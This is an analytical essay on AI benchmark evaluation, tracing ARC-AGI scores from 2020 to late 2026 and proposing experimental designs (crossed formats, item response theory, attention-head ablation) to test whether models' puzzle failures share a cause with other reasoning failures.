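Language models took four years to go from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 (GPT-3 in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o in 2024), according to Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024). In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI had trained this version on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains, and scored only 53.0% at medium effort.

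The rules in ARC-AGI-2 take several steps to work out. A typical task takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the released o3 scored 3.0% on it, and scores under 5% are mostly noise. Eighteen months later, models had nearly saturated it too. The 2026 scores from June onwards in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
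|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 53.0% | 3.0% | |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

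ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, tests whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game behaves, work out the goal and plan a route to it. The score for each level is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from people playing for the first time. A model that takes twice as many actions as they do gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only one-fifteenth of the total. A model that finished the first level of every game at human speed, and nothing else, would score about 6.7%. The best models of March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they can hardly have got past the opening levels.

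The ARC Prize researchers argue in *ARC-AGI-3* that the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came from models that reason at length before answering. Models without this ability still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, however large they were.

The researchers also suspect that practice explains part of the rise in scores. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. A developer could use a model to invent and solve ARC-like tasks, check the answers with a program and train the model on the correct solutions, repeating the process millions of times. This would also help with the private test tasks, because they closely resemble the public ones. Scores produced by such practice would be weak evidence that reasoning improved elsewhere. ARC Prize therefore made the hidden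 games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones.

### What the adapted setup changed

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the standard setup, the program that shows the model each frame and carries out its moves. This setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest parts of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters.

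OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one setup for all developers to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It has since begun to publish results from both. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

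| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted setup, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Astra needed the extra reasoning mainly when it kept losing its earlier thoughts. With the adapted setup and maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games.

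The gap between the setups remained in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that ARC Prize scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he gives Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. Fable 5.2 therefore beats Astra on the standard setup, but Astra is slightly ahead in ARC Prize's table, where the highest scores appear to come from the adapted setup.

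The standard setup compares models more evenly, but the adapted one is closer to how people play, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% greatly understated its ability to work out unfamiliar games, as its near-perfect score in the *VISTA* experiment also suggests.

But the models themselves must also have improved, because OpenAI's models went from 0.2% in March to 62.7% in September on the standard setup. Some of this improvement may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize describes how Astra recorded each game in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. Precise notes are especially useful when everything else is about to be dropped from the model's memory.

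There is also some evidence that difficulty reading the board was not the main obstacle. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a strategy program that researchers at Duke had written. It received the frames in the same way both times, so it must have been able to read that board well enough to win. In another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the program, which is compatible with almost any explanation.

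### Whether other skills waited for the puzzles

Some models became excellent at mathematics while still failing ARC, which should not have happened if they failed ARC because they lacked something that all reasoning needs. In May 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 41.8% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which is within the range of noise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that the same model had scored 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition. The mathematics score may have come from different settings, but no plausible difference in settings would close a gap that wide.

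GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved an open problem in mathematics when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Because it scored higher with the adapted setup, this contrast mostly shows how much a test can understate an ability.

The rise on ARC-AGI-1 fits the general-limit view much better. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024 but barely improved on the benchmark. Then models that reasoned at length scored higher, and they soon became useful for programming. According to ARC Prize, no other benchmark of the time pinpointed this change. A defender of the general-limit view could say that earlier models lacked a general ability to work through unfamiliar problems, that ARC-AGI-1 exposed this gap, and that one innovation, reasoning at length, filled it.

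This is the best historical evidence for a shared cause, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI used ARC's own training tasks to train the version of o3 that made the breakthrough, so it is unclear how much of its score came from reasoning it had learned elsewhere. Reasoning at length could also improve results on both the puzzles and other reasoning tasks even if models had failed at them for different reasons.

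ARC Prize's own account of reasoning models is also closer to the separate-skills view than to the idea of a general ability. Its researchers say these models do well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and where a program can check their answers during training. In March 2026 they described models as still "bound to task-specific training", with the training now done on chains of reasoning instead of answers. GPT-6 Astra's success six months later, in hidden games designed to be unfamiliar, is some evidence against the separate-skills view.

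### What it means to fail one test and pass another

Researchers call it a dissociation when a system passes one test but fails another. A dissociation may suggest that the two tests need different abilities, but it doesn't prove it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that language models score above 90% in many categories of MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal" challenges. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed 20% on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) finds that models do much better on visual puzzles than on abstract questions like those in IQ tests, and suggests that recognising patterns and discovering rules are independent capacities.

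Neither conclusion follows, because A may be harder. Being able to run five kilometres but not a marathon doesn't show that someone has two separate abilities. Similarly, o4-mini's results are compatible with a single reasoning ability if ARC-AGI-2 needs more of it than competition mathematics does. People find the mathematics much harder, but the order of difficulty may be different for a model.

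If one system passes test A and fails test B, while another fails A and passes B, the difficulty of the tests cannot explain both results. If both scores depended only on one ability, and more of it never lowered a score, the system that did better on A would have more of that ability and could not do worse on B. Because it does do worse on B, at least one of the tests must depend on something else.

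### Solvers that can do only puzzles

The best example of the reverse case is Vision ARC, the model that Hu and colleagues trained from scratch on nothing but ARC data. It has 18 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, a language model built for reasoning. Vision ARC treats each task as turning one picture into another, in three stages:

1. It trains on 400 public tasks, each with about 1,000 extra computer-generated examples.
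2. For each new task, it trains again on the two to four demonstrations, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. This takes about 70 seconds.
3. It predicts the answer from 510 shifted and resized versions of the test grid, and submits the two most common predictions.

A single Vision ARC model scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of models with 73 million parameters in total scored 60.4%, about the same as the human average of 60.2% that the researchers cite. Among language models, DeepSeek R1 scored 15.8% and GPT-5 scored 44.0%. They were tested on a different set of tasks, so small differences mean little, but R1 scored far below Vision ARC. Vision ARC cannot read a mathematics problem and can produce only coloured grids.

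Other specialised systems show the same pattern. ARC Prize reports that a solver with 4 billion parameters from a team at NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) describes a program, GenVerOpt, that beat people on 379 puzzles about how shapes move over time. The language models tested scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, even with worked examples or extra training.

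So a single ability cannot explain the scores of both these solvers and the language models. This weakens the claim that an ARC score measures reasoning in general, since a system can match the average person on ARC-AGI-1 without being able to reason about anything else. The result is consistent with the statistical analysis in which puzzles had a separate axis.

But opposite dissociations do not show that language models' failures on puzzles and on other tasks have separate causes. A pocket calculator beats a mathematician at long division and cannot prove a theorem, yet a tired mathematician may do worse at both for the same reason. Suppose that a puzzle score is general reasoning plus skill with grids, and that a mathematics score is general reasoning plus mathematical knowledge:

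| | General reasoning | Skill with grids | Mathematical knowledge | Puzzle score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Puzzle solver | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The two systems rank in opposite orders on the two tests. But raising the language model's general reasoning from 4 to 8 would raise both of its scores by four points, so a lack of general reasoning could still help cause its failures on both. Vision ARC uses a different method to reach its score, so we cannot infer from its success what a language model lacks.

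About half of Vision ARC's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 came from treating the grid as a picture. Hu and colleagues began with a plain version of the network and added features suited to pictures, such as recording each cell's position in two dimensions and training on grids of different sizes. These features raised its accuracy by 27.7 points, to 54.5%. Language models that receive ARC grids as digits lack these features, which may be part of why they did so badly on tasks that a tiny network could solve.

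Even the combined version of Vision ARC scored only 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules have more steps. It was also trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids, and under Chollet's definition, skill that comes from so much training is weaker evidence of intelligence.

### Puzzles given as pictures in 2026

Most models receive ARC puzzles as text, so their success on ARC does not show that they can solve puzzles presented as images. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but averaged 70.9% on VRIQ's abstract picture puzzles, about 19 points below people. Its VRIQ score was still far better than what models achieved on similar puzzles in 2024.

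On some other picture tasks, models that excelled at ARC failed almost completely. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 realistic images that nobody can take in at a glance. The tasks include following a rope through a tangle to list the labels along it, and counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Claude Fable 5, which had scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 a month earlier, solved 3.5%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and three people averaged 96.1%.

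These tasks tell the model exactly what to do, so it has no rule to discover. The failures must come mostly from how it looks at the images, and more reasoning barely helped. These results fit both the poor-perception view and Budny and colleagues' idea that models cannot work through a picture step by step. They are hard to reconcile with a single limit on all reasoning, because such a limit should also have shown up on ARC-AGI-2. However, the researchers designed the images to defeat a model that describes a picture once and then works from the description, so the scores do not represent picture tasks in general.

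Models do considerably better when they can write code. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), three coding agents, which can write and run programs to analyse an image, averaged between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1 across 100 visual tasks. On a task modelled on Raven's matrices, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both scored 1.000, and Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.935. Coding agents also did better than plain models on the images from Zhang and colleagues, but still solved only 24.7% to 50.6%. Programs can measure a clean drawing exactly, but on realistic images they make mistakes that the model often fails to detect. For matrices, at least, finding the rule no longer seems to be a serious obstacle once a model can read the picture reliably.

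Models can still fail on clean drawings when they work without code. *StateSight* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on spatial puzzles and asked them to show their working. Perception errors were more common than reasoning errors. Of 116 wrong responses, 72 reconstructed the image incorrectly and 41, more than a third, used faulty reasoning.

The evidence on Bongard problems is older than the newest models. *RuleForge* (2026) says that multimodal models still struggle to find abstract rules, but it relies on earlier analyses rather than tests of the newest models.

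Models that did well on ARC did not always do well even on other coloured-grid puzzles. The tasks in *ARCANA* look like ARC tasks, but their rules imitate things in the world, such as melting ice or rings dropping onto a post. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, yet it solved only 7.2% of these tasks in 12 attempts at each, half of them with pictures. People solved 58.4% in one attempt. The gap between the model's two scores is weaker evidence for separate skills than it looks, because the ARC-AGI-2 score came from a version of Opus 4.5 with a large allowance for reasoning, while the ARCANA researchers left it on its default settings. GPT-5.2, tested in the same way, solved 48.3% of the ARCANA tasks.

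The newest models also fail at some predictions for reasons that have little to do with vision. In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) showed them drawings of chain reactions made of ramps, seesaws and dominoes, and asked which people in the scene would be hit. The scenes come in pairs that differ in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, which determines whether one particular person is hit. Models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 were right about that person at most 75% of the time. Giving the same answer for both scenes in a pair would be right 50% of the time.

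Replacing the picture with exact coordinates improved the Claude 5.5 models' accuracy by at most six points. But when Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed, the leading models reached 80% to 92% accuracy. They could mostly see the scene and do the arithmetic, but did not work out on their own what to calculate. People may also find these scenes hard, since the two versions can differ by a quarter of a grid square. GPT-6 Astra reliably finds the rules of ARC's grids and games, so whatever it lacks here does not limit all of its reasoning. A defender of the general-limit view could still count its errors on these scenes as a failure to find the relevant rule.

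## How to test for a shared cause

Most studies so far have changed several things at once. To find out whether puzzle failures share a cause with other failures, a team would have to vary each suspected cause separately, then intervene on it inside a model. Researchers have already built most of the tools for this, though mainly for other tasks.

### The same rule in three formats

In a crossed design, the researcher tests every combination of the factors that might matter. For abstract puzzles, these could be the format, the difficulty of the rule and the visual load, meaning how many objects a picture contains and how many features they share.

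Take an invented matrix in which the number of dots in the third column equals the number in the first minus the number in the second. The top rows have 5, 2 and 3 dots, then 8, 4 and 4. The last row has 6, 1 and a gap, so the answer is 5. The team would write three versions:

- a picture of the matrix
- exact text, which lists every dot in every cell with its colour, size and position
- a real-world story, in which Ann, Ben and Cal pick 5, 2 and 3 apples on Monday and 8, 4 and 4 on Tuesday, and the solver must say how many Cal picks on Wednesday if Ann picks 6 and Ben picks 1

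The exact text has to include colours and sizes, even though they don't matter here, because leaving them out would give away part of the rule. The story must not reveal the rule either. For example, if Ben ate two of Ann's five apples and Cal counted the rest, anyone would know to subtract.

The team could make the rule harder by adding a colour change from row to row. It could raise the visual load by scattering squares of the same colours among the dots. The text version would then list the squares too.

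Few benchmarks allow this comparison. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) notes that most multimodal benchmarks never present the same question in different formats. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues pair abstract puzzles with real-world ones, but match them only by category, so one set may have harder rules than the other. *Mind's Eye* (2026) comes closer because its puzzle generator varies sources of difficulty, such as how far a figure rotates, independently of colour, layout and texture. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) has separate settings for grid size and rule complexity. Each of its wrong options breaks exactly one requirement of the right answer, so a model's wrong choice suggests which requirement it missed.

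The table below uses invented accuracies, in per cent, to show the pattern each of the four views predicts. The text and story rows are averages over both levels of visual load.

| Version | General limit | Poor perception | One visual weakness | Separate skills: matrices | Separate skills: grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, easy rule, few objects | 85 | 50 | 95 | 90 | 35 |
| Picture, easy rule, many objects | 80 | 40 | 45 | 85 | 30 |
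| Picture, hard rule, few objects | 35 | 45 | 90 | 85 | 25 |
| Picture, hard rule, many objects | 30 | 35 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Exact text, easy rule | 85 | 95 | 95 | 60 | 95 |
| Exact text, hard rule | 35 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Story, easy rule | 85 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 50 |
| Story, hard rule | 35 | 90 | 90 | 25 | 25 |

If an imaginary model has a general limit on reasoning, a harder rule lowers its score by 50 points in every format. If it perceives pictures badly, switching from pictures to text raises its score by 50 points on average, and the difficulty of the rule hardly matters. If its only weakness is crowded scenes, extra objects lower its score by 50 points, but only in pictures. Each of these three patterns should appear in both matrices and grids. If the model's skills are separate, the pattern depends on what it has practised, which in this example is matrices as pictures and grids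 as text.

Harder rules lower people's scores too, so the first pattern supports a general limit only if people lose much less than 50 points. Even then, it would only be evidence of a limit on finding rules. To show that the limit affects all reasoning, the team would also have to test the same models on tasks that supply the rules, such as writing proofs, and find that they do badly on those.

The team should also score finding the rule and applying it separately, because the format can affect them in opposite ways. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that, on ARC tasks, pictures improved o4-mini's performance by 3.0% when stating the rule but reduced it by 20.5% when applying the rule. A single score would have combined the small gain with the large drop.

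### Separating an ability from the way it is tested

With results from many models, the team could also check which scores rise and fall together. These correlations are hard to interpret, partly because two tests may correlate because they share a format, rather than because they measure the same ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed psychologists how to distinguish these two explanations. They treated every test as a combination of a trait (the ability or characteristic being measured) and a method (the way of measuring it). They recommended measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

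In their invented example, the correlations for one test are:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same trait, measured by another method | 0.57 |
| Another trait, measured by the same method | 0.51 |
| Another trait, measured by another method | 0.22 |

The correlation of 0.57 is evidence that the two methods measure the same trait, because it is higher than both other values. Two different traits correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, but only at 0.22 when different methods do, so that gap comes from the method.

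In real data, two traits measured by the same method often correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren that measured courtesy and honesty in two ways. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked each other more than they reflected either virtue.

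For puzzles, the traits could be rule-finding, counting and deduction, and the methods could be pictures, exact text and stories. If a single rule-finding ability explains why some models do better than others, rule-finding scores on pictures should correlate more strongly with rule-finding scores on text than with counting scores on pictures. If perception explains the differences, scores on the picture tests should correlate most strongly with each other, whatever trait they are meant to measure.

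In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, and found that a benchmark's format can matter more than its subject. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal had more in common with other multiple-choice tests than with refusal tests that required written answers.

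These benchmarks do not cover every ability in every format, so they are not a full crossed design. Desai and colleagues also did not adjust for differences in models' overall strength, which can make unrelated abilities look alike. They suggest removing the main dimension of the scores first, but that would be a mistake when testing for a general limit, because it would also remove any general reasoning ability.

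Unlike correlations, the crossed design can also reveal a weakness that every model shares, because a team can run it on a single model and compare its results with people's.

### One ability or several

A benchmark's total score treats an easy question and a hard one as equal. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version is

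P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance rises to 73% when *a* is 1 and to 88% when *a* is 2.

To test whether two benchmarks need one ability or two, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers on each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, using either a single ability per model or a separate one for each benchmark. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so there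 was no sign that reasoning and knowledge are distinct. The method can detect a difference, since separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, extended the theory to questions with pictures. Their method, M3IRT, splits a model's ability into four parts:

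ability = base + image part + text part + cross-modal part

M3IRT separates the image, text and cross-modal parts of a model's ability, and splits each question's difficulty in the same way. The image part counts only if the model receives the picture, the text part only if it receives the question's text, and the cross-modal part only if it receives both. To estimate the parts, the researchers gave 24 vision-language models questions from three benchmarks with both picture and text, with only one of them, or with neither. When both were missing, the models had only the instructions or answer options to guess from.

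On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the best model had high cross-modal ability, while the next two scored well mainly through their text ability. Many questions needed no picture, including one that was easy for anyone who knew enough about artists. A total score would credit a model for answering such questions as if it had understood the picture.

But M3IRT cannot test for a shared cause in its present form, because its text-only condition removes the picture without replacing the information in it. An AI model that reasons well may still fail when the table it needs is missing, so its estimated text ability partly reflects what it can guess. A team could instead fit this kind of statistical model to results from the crossed design, where every format contains all the information. The team could then test whether a version with a single rule-finding ability or one with a separate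 ability for each format better predicts answers that were not used in the fitting. Both versions would also need a term for how well the AI model reads each format.

Uebayashi and colleagues also tested whether the questions that required models to combine picture and text required people to do so too. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark in three of the four formats. The correlation between M3IRT's cross-modal difficulty and how much people gained from having both picture and text was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, close to zero on MMMU and slightly negative on MathVista. The MMMU and MathVista comparisons are weak because the workers got only 41% and 23% of those questions right. Still, the results are another reason to check measurement invariance before interpreting a model's score as if it were a person's.

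### Failures that remain when both parts succeed

A model might read a picture correctly and reason well from text, but still fail when it has to do both. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built the MathLens benchmark to count such failures. It has 926 geometry problems, each with a formal list of facts, such as the size of an angle or which points lie on a line. A program turns each list into a diagram, an equivalent text description and an average of seven questions about single facts. One question, for example, is which of two angles measures 50 degrees.

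If a model gets a diagram problem wrong, its other answers determine how the researchers classify the failure:

| Questions about single facts | Problem given as text | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Perception |
| Right | Wrong | Reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | Perception and reasoning |
| Right | Right | Multimodal-specific |

All the models in this selection did better with text than with diagrams:

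| Model | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.1% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 82.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 84.1% | 64.4% |

Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced failures of perception and reasoning, but many of those problems moved into the multimodal-specific category instead of being solved. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with mathematics problems printed as pictures. The model solved the problems as text and could extract the text from the pictures, but it did worse when it had to work directly from the pictures. The paper suggests that pictures may not activate the reasoning that the same content activates as text.

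If this is right, poor perception and poor reasoning are not the only possible causes. However, the multimodal-specific category probably includes some ordinary perception failures. Each question about a fact has two options, so a model that cannot see the fact will still pass half the time by guessing. The model also learns from the question what to look for, while in the full problem it has to find the relevant lines and angles itself. Chung and colleagues accept that trouble locating things in the diagram may account for some of these failures.

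Small errors in seeing may also spoil many problems even when scores on single facts are high. o3 answered between 93% and 100% of these single-fact questions correctly, depending on the type of fact. But a model that is right 95% of the time on each of seven independent facts gets all seven right only about 70% of the time.

A version for abstract puzzles would need another part, because these puzzles require a model to discover a rule, while geometry problems test whether it can apply known theorems. For a matrix, the team would ask about single facts (such as the colour of the lines in one cell), give the puzzle as exact text, and supply the rule to see whether the model can apply it. The team should also give each text puzzle in two wordings. Some models will solve one and fail the other, and the team should subtract the rate at which this happens before attributing the remaining failures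 to the picture.

### Disabling parts of a model

Scores alone cannot show whether two tasks use the same parts of a model. A researcher with access to the model's internals can disable a component and measure which tasks it affects, as in the experiments on the search heads that help models find objects. If disabling one component lowers performance on several tasks about equally, and disabling others of the same size does not, the tasks rely on that same component.

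Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, used this approach in November to look for attention heads that serve one visual skill and not others. They studied counting, judging position, comparing sizes and comparing distances in three open models. Their method has four main steps:

1. Prepare pairs of pictures that give different answers to the same question, such as how many people are present.
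2. Run the model on one picture, replace the output of a single head with its output for the other picture, and measure how far the model's answer shifts.
3. Select the heads that contribute more to one skill than to any of the others.
4. Disable or reverse the selected heads and count how many right answers become wrong, subtracting the effect of doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

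Li and Li define separability as the harm to the intended skill minus the largest harm to any other skill. A positive score means that the heads matter mostly for the skill they were selected for. These are the results, in percentage points:

| Heads selected for | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 28.9 | 43.9 | 18.8 |
| Position | 6.3 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| Size | 13.3 | 23.6 | 17.2 |
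| Distance | 20.8 | 24.7 | 13.1 |

Counting, size and distance each depend on some attention heads that the other skills need much less. Position is less distinct, since in two of the models, disabling the heads selected for position harmed another skill more than it harmed position. For questions that combined two skills, disabling both sets of heads usually did more damage than disabling one set along with random heads, by 3 to 8 points on average. But for questions that combined distance and size, the heads selected for counting and position mattered at least as much as those selected for distance and size in all three models.

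Li and Li deliberately selected heads that differ between skills, so these results do not show that the skills are largely separate. When they instead took the 20 heads that contributed most to each skill in Qwen2.5-VL, the average separability was −4.7, meaning that interfering with those heads typically harmed some other skill more than the intended one. This suggests that the most important heads for one skill are often important for others.

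The format of the answers can also distort this kind of test. Li and Li gave models answer options written either as phrases, such as "4 people", or as letters. Heads selected using phrases had a separability of 40.1 when tested with phrases but only 6.7 when tested with letters, so some of them must have been involved in producing phrase answers. Li and Li therefore selected heads using both formats, as well as photographs, cartoons and oil paintings.

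To apply the method to abstract puzzles, a team would look for heads that contribute to matrices, Bongard problems, counting and reasoning in text. Finding such heads would not show that they cause the failures, because disabling a shared component can impair every task that uses it, even if the model's original failures on those tasks have unrelated causes. The team would therefore also need to test whether repairing a component corrects the failures. One way is to record the component's output while the model solves a puzzle from text, then insert that output when the model fails the same puzzle as a picture. If the same kind of repair also corrected failures on other tasks, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared cause than disabling the component alone.

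### Making the comparison fair

A team that compares many models should choose ones with similar release dates and computing budgets, to limit the influence of developers' effort. It can also split the models by release date and repeat the analysis in each group. Desai and colleagues did this for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and their main findings held in both groups.

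Models from the same family are not independent evidence, so ten versions of Claude provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. *SEAM* (2025) reports that, on problems given as text, agreement scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 between GPT models and from 0.77 to 0.82 between Claude models, compared with 0.64 to 0.75 between families. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from only 31 families. To allow for this, they repeatedly resampled whole families at random, with some drawn more than once, and recalculated each result to see how much it varied.

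Researchers should test the same model in every format and check that learning to process images has not damaged its reasoning in text. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) does this with spatial puzzles. Qwen3-VL-32B scored about as well on text as Qwen3-32B, which cannot process images. Its score fell from about 10% with text alone to 2.8% with both text and pictures, so the pictures must have caused the drop.

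People and models also need comparable conditions. The ConceptARC data that Beger and colleagues used include people's rules only for tasks those people solved, so we cannot tell how often people found the right rule but produced the wrong grid, as the models did. A new study should record everyone's rule for every task. If models can run code or enlarge the picture, people should have similar aids, such as a magnifier and somewhere to take notes.

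A team testing for a shared cause should publish its predictions for unseen tasks before running those tasks, because explaining old scores is easier than predicting new ones. The ADeLe Team shows that useful predictions are possible. Its method rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and estimates a model's level on each. For 15 language models, its predictions of which questions a model would get right had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.85 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks. A shared-cause theory should predict failures better than a model's average score does. Otherwise, it adds nothing to the observation that some models are stronger than others.

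The team should also say in advance which results would count against each view:

| View | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| General limit | Models match people on hard rules in text and stories, and fall behind only with pictures |
| Poor perception | Most failures remain when models get every fact as text and can answer questions about the layout |
| One visual weakness | Extra objects with shared features lower models' scores no more than people's |
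| Separate skills | Repairing one component corrects failures in several puzzle families and in text |

A test for a shared cause needs numerical thresholds. Suppose a team believes one component causes failures on both matrices and rule-finding in text. It could commit in advance to dropping this claim if a repair raises matrix accuracy by at least 20 points but text accuracy by less than 5. It would have to show that the text score had room to rise, for example by training a copy of the model directly on the text problems. It would also need enough questions to tell a 5-point gain from none. With 400 questions before the repair, a different 400 after it, and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the change is about 7 points, which is too wide. With 1,600 each time, it falls to about 3.5 points.

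## What a shared cause would change in evaluation

People usually test an AI model to learn how it will perform on tasks they have not tested. A company may want to know whether a model that fails puzzles will also make mistakes with insurance claims. A safety team may want to know whether a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability can be released without extra safeguards. Whether they can tell from a low score depends on what caused it.

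### How much seventeen benchmarks measure

If a general limit caused most failures, evaluators could use a few puzzles to predict failures on other tasks. A company that had no benchmark for insurance claims could give a dozen candidate models some new puzzles and reject the models that did badly. It could also skip many other tests, because they would mostly measure the same thing.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much correlated benchmarks repeat each other. Suppose that scores on *k* benchmarks all have a variance of 1 and that every two benchmarks correlate at *r*. The average of the *k* scores then has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*. The average of *n* uncorrelated scores has a variance of 1 ÷ *n*. If the two variances are equal,

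*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, which makes *n* 17 ÷ 12.68, or about 1.3. In this sense, the 17 benchmarks carry about as much independent information as 1.3 uncorrelated ones. More benchmarks would hardly help, because *n* cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or about 1.4.

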